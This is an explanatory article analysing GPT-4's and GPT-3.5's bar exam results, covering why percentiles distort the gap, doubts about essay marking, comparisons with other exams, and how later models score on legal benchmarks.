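GPT-4 scored 85 points more than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam. The gain in percentiles depends heavily on which test-takers the models are compared with. OpenAI's figures imply a rise of 80 percentile points, while the estimates in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* range from 45 to 88.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBE questions right | 49.2% | 75.7% | 26.5 percentage points |
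| UBE total | 213 | 298 | 85 points |
| Distance from the average first-time taker | 2.1 standard deviations below | 0.3 above | 2.4 standard deviations |
| Percentile among February takers | 2nd | 90th | 88 |
| Percentile among July takers | 1st | 68th | 67 |
| Percentile among first-time takers | 2nd | 62nd | 60 |
| Percentile among first-time takers who passed | 0th | 45th | 45 |

In their abstract, Katz and colleagues call the MBE result a "26% increase", meaning 26 percentage points. GPT-4 got 54% more questions right than ChatGPT (the model that OpenAI labelled GPT-3.5) and got about half as many wrong.

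About half of GPT-4's 85-point lead comes from the MBE, which a computer marked. The other 43 points depend on how the researchers graded the written answers and converted the marks to points. If written marks had a standard deviation of 0.7, as in the invented state described earlier, GPT-4 would lead by 28 points on the written half and by about 70 in total.

### Why percentiles distort the gap

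Scores on a bell curve cluster around the average, so someone who improves from half a standard deviation below average to half a standard deviation above it overtakes 38% of the group. Someone who improves by the same amount overtakes only 14% if they start two standard deviations below average, and 2% if they start two above.

GPT-4's 85-point gain started at scores that few candidates get and ended at scores that many get. On Martínez's curve for first-time takers, the first half of the gain moves a candidate from the 2nd percentile to the 18th, and the second half from the 18th to the 62nd. No 85-point gain on this curve could produce a rise of 80 percentile points, since the largest possible rise is about 78, for a candidate who goes from 245 to 330.

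Martínez still calls the improvement impressive, "arguably equally or even more so" because GPT-3.5 started lower than people had assumed. This is reasonable, since the jump was about as large as OpenAI's percentiles suggested, although it started and finished at lower percentiles. The rise OpenAI reported, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, is 2.6 standard deviations on a bell curve. Martínez's estimate for first-time takers is 2.4, and the July percentiles imply about 2.8.

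### Was the bar exam an outlier?

Martínez found the bar result startling because the rise of 80 percentile points far exceeded the rise on any other exam OpenAI reported, and because GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on exams that mainly test writing.

The table compares the bar exam with some of the other exams, using Martínez's percentiles for the bar and OpenAI's for the rest. The last column converts percentiles to standard deviations by assuming that scores follow a bell curve, so it is only a rough guide.

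| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Percentile points | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, first-time takers | 2nd | 62nd | 60 | 2.4 |
| USABO semifinal (biology olympiad) | about 32nd | 99th or above | at least 67 | at least 2.8 |
| GRE Quantitative | 25th | 80th | 55 | 1.5 |
| LSAT | 40th | 88th | 48 | 1.4 |
| GRE Verbal | 63rd | 99th | 36 | 2.0 |
| GRE Writing | 54th | 54th | 0 | 0 |

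With the corrected percentiles, the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on the bar exam is no longer an outlier, since the jump on the biology olympiad was larger. Martínez was right to doubt the 90th-percentile figure, but the size of the corrected jump is no further reason to doubt GPT-4's score.

Percentiles also distort the improvement on other exams. GPT-4 gained fewer percentile points over GPT-3.5 on GRE Verbal than on the LSAT, but more standard deviations, because its verbal score was near the top of the scale. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, GPT-4 had a rating of 392 and GPT-3.5 had 260. Both were below the 5th percentile, so the percentiles show no improvement.

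The jump was even larger on a medical exam than on the bar. In *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5*, Freedman and Nappier (2023) tested both models on the multiple-choice exam that plastic surgery trainees in the US take each year. On the 2021 exam, GPT-3.5 answered 51% of questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 78%, almost the same gain as on the MBE. These scores placed them at the 3rd and 97th percentiles of trainees. On the 2022 exam, they scored 54% and 75%, which placed them at the 8th and 88th percentiles.

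GPT-4's results on this exam are probably too high. Freedman and Nappier gave it only the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and assumed it would get the rest right. When they tested it on 25 of those remaining questions, it got three wrong. At that rate, its real scores would be about 72% and 69%, which are around the 85th and 65th percentiles on a bell curve fitted to the published percentiles. The rises from GPT-3.5 would still be 82 and 57 percentile points, so the bar exam's 60-point rise looks quite ordinary for a professional exam.

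### The flat scores on writing exams

The surgery exam has no essays, so its results can't be used to answer Martínez's other argument, which is about essay marking. GPT-4 got the same marks as GPT-3.5 on GRE Writing and on both AP English exams, yet it averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the written half of the bar exam, compared with 2.9 for ChatGPT. Martínez infers that the researchers may have marked GPT-4's essays too generously, and cites other research in which GPT-4 did worse than the average student on law school exams.

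Coarse marks could hide some improvement. A 2 in AP English Language covers the 14th to the 44th percentile, so a model could improve a lot and still get a 2. But both models got 4 out of 6 on GRE Writing, where a gain of 1.3 marks would have shown. GPT-4 probably didn't improve nearly as much at general writing as it did on the bar essays.

Bar essays reward knowledge of the law as well as good writing. GPT-4's answer on expert testimony was better than ChatGPT's largely because it stated a condition that ChatGPT left out. The MBE, which needs no human grading, shows that GPT-4 was much better at applying legal rules. This skill should raise its essay marks even if its prose was no better.

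The results by subject fit this explanation only partly. In evidence law, ChatGPT got 50% of MBE questions right and GPT-4 got 85%, and the essay mark rose from 3.7 to 5.0. In real property, the MBE result rose least of all the subjects, from 68% to 80%, but the essay mark rose most, from 2.7 to 4.2. With only one essay per subject, this could easily be chance, but it is also consistent with uneven marking.

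Legal essays are hard to mark consistently. *SoK*, a review of research on grading legal answers (Nagl, 2026), describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17. Katz and colleagues also report no scoring guide, and they agreed on each mark together, so there are no independent marks to average. Random errors in their marks should largely cancel out over eight answers, but a shared preference for GPT-4's answers would not.

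*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) gives another reason for caution about essay scores. Experts graded answers by GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 successor to GPT-4. It averaged between 16 and 18 out of 100, depending on the prompt, and the experts put every answer in the lowest category. This shows that a good mark in one legal system may not carry over to another, though it doesn't show that GPT-4's American marks were wrong.

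### From exam scores to legal ability

People who quote "bottom 10% to top 10%" usually want to show more than an improvement on one exam. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam.
2. The difference reflects how fast AI was improving, and not some peculiarity of the two models.
3. People who do better on the bar exam tend to be better at legal work.
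4. The same is true of language models.
5. Therefore, AI made a leap in legal ability between the two models.

Nobody in the dispute denies that GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5, but two scores can't show a trend. Katz and colleagues partly address this by testing older models on the MBE. GPT-2 could not process the questions consistently. Three small models from the GPT-3 family (Ada, Curie and Babbage) scored 8.5%, 22.8% and 23.9%, all below the 25% expected from guessing.

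| Model | MBE questions right |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 45.1% |
| ChatGPT | 49.2% |
| GPT-4 | 75.7% |

Scores had been rising before GPT-4, so its lead did not come from comparing it with one unusually weak model. GPT-4's gain was larger than the previous two gains combined. Four models are still too few to tell whether progress was speeding up, especially as OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or how much computing power it used.

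The link between the exam and legal work is also open to doubt. Martínez points out that the UBE tests general legal principles instead of the law of any particular state, and that practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. The strongest counterargument is that GPT-4 also improved on the practical tasks, which resemble a junior lawyer's work much more closely.

One of these tasks concerned a marriage with links to two fictional states, Franklin and Columbia. GPT-4 correctly concluded that Columbia's law would govern an annulment, while ChatGPT cited the wrong section of the relevant legal authority and chose the wrong state's law. ChatGPT also assumed that a Franklin court could divide property outside Franklin, but GPT-4 correctly said that the court could not.

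Another objection is that a language model has an unfair advantage in recalling the law. Human candidates sit the exam without books, but GPT-4 learned from a vast amount of text, so Martínez argues that it effectively takes the exam "open-book". Oranje was disappointed for a similar reason that it didn't get a perfect score. This is a good objection to ranking GPT-4 among people, since a practising lawyer can look up a rule that a candidate has to memorise.

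Memorization is a weaker objection to the comparison between the models, because both learned from huge amounts of text. GPT-4 may have recalled more of it, but that can't easily explain its lead on the practical tasks. The materials supplied with those tasks can contradict real law, so Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to do worse on them than on the essays. But its lead over ChatGPT was slightly larger on the practical tasks (1.4 marks) than on the essays (1.2). However, there were only two tasks, and the same people graded them.

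The weakest step in the argument is generalizing from people to language models. A person who does very well on the multiple-choice half of the exam can usually write a decent legal essay. But GPT-4 did much worse on the written half than on the multiple-choice half, and a single total or percentile doesn't show that difference.

Newer models show similar unevenness on other countries' exams. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on all four of the Indian multiple-choice exams in the study. On three written papers from another Indian exam, all five graders gave Gemini a lower total than they gave the human candidate, by 9 to 50 marks.

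*TW-LegalBench* (2026) reports better results for written answers on Taiwan's bar exam, where five models reached the threshold for admission. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 came close to the average score of admitted candidates. But other language models graded these answers, so human examiners need to confirm the results.

### What later models can do

By 2025, a version of Llama 3 small enough to run on consumer hardware could average about 52% on the MBE after Fernandes and colleagues trained it on 20 practice questions per subject. That is slightly better than ChatGPT's 49.2% in 2023.

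Larger models score far higher than GPT-4. *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026), a press release from the legal AI company Descrybe, gives results for what appears to be the same practice exam Katz and colleagues used. ChatGPT 5.2 got 93.5% of the questions right, Gemini 3 Pro 92% and Claude Opus 4.5 88.5%. Descrybe was promoting its own system, which got 100%, and it acknowledges that the questions may have been in any of the systems' training data.

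The improvement from GPT-4 to ChatGPT 5.2 would barely show in percentiles. GPT-4's best average in Martínez's trials, 79.5%, was already at the 95th percentile of July takers, so a later model could gain at most five percentile points. But at that score GPT-4 still got about one question in five wrong, compared with about one in fifteen for ChatGPT 5.2.

Researchers now have little reason to report a separate bar exam score. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) include the MBE as one of a dozen tests in a single score for legal reasoning. LLM Stats' *Uniform Bar Exam* leaderboard lists only GPT-4, with a score of "0.900". This seems to be OpenAI's disputed percentile, since 298 out of 400 would be 0.745.

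Tests of short legal reasoning tasks no longer separate the best models well either. In October 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) scored within 0.3 percentage points of each other, at 88% to 89%.

Tests closer to legal practice leave more room for improvement, but the results depend heavily on the scoring. The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal AI company Harvey, has more than 1,200 tasks modelled on law firm work. Blockchain News (2026) reports that the best model in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, met every grading criterion on only 7.1% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues report a score of 86.9% on the same benchmark for its successor, Opus 4.8.

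The newer model may well be better, but most of the difference probably comes from giving credit for partly correct work. The benchmark has about 60 criteria per task, and a model that met each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 60 on only about 5% of tasks. The stricter score suggests that a lawyer would still have to check nearly every piece of work, while the more generous one suggests that most of it would be right.

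Ten jurisdictions gave the NextGen UBE in July 2026, while 44 still gave the older exam, according to NCBE. ABA Journal's *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* reports that the old UBE will end in February 2028. On the new exam, two graders will mark each written answer independently, as Nagl notes, a safeguard that the 2023 study lacked. The new exam is scored from 500 to 750, and NCBE warns in *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) against comparing its scores with those of the older one. A future model's NextGen score will therefore not be comparable with GPT-3.5's 213 or GPT-4's 298.
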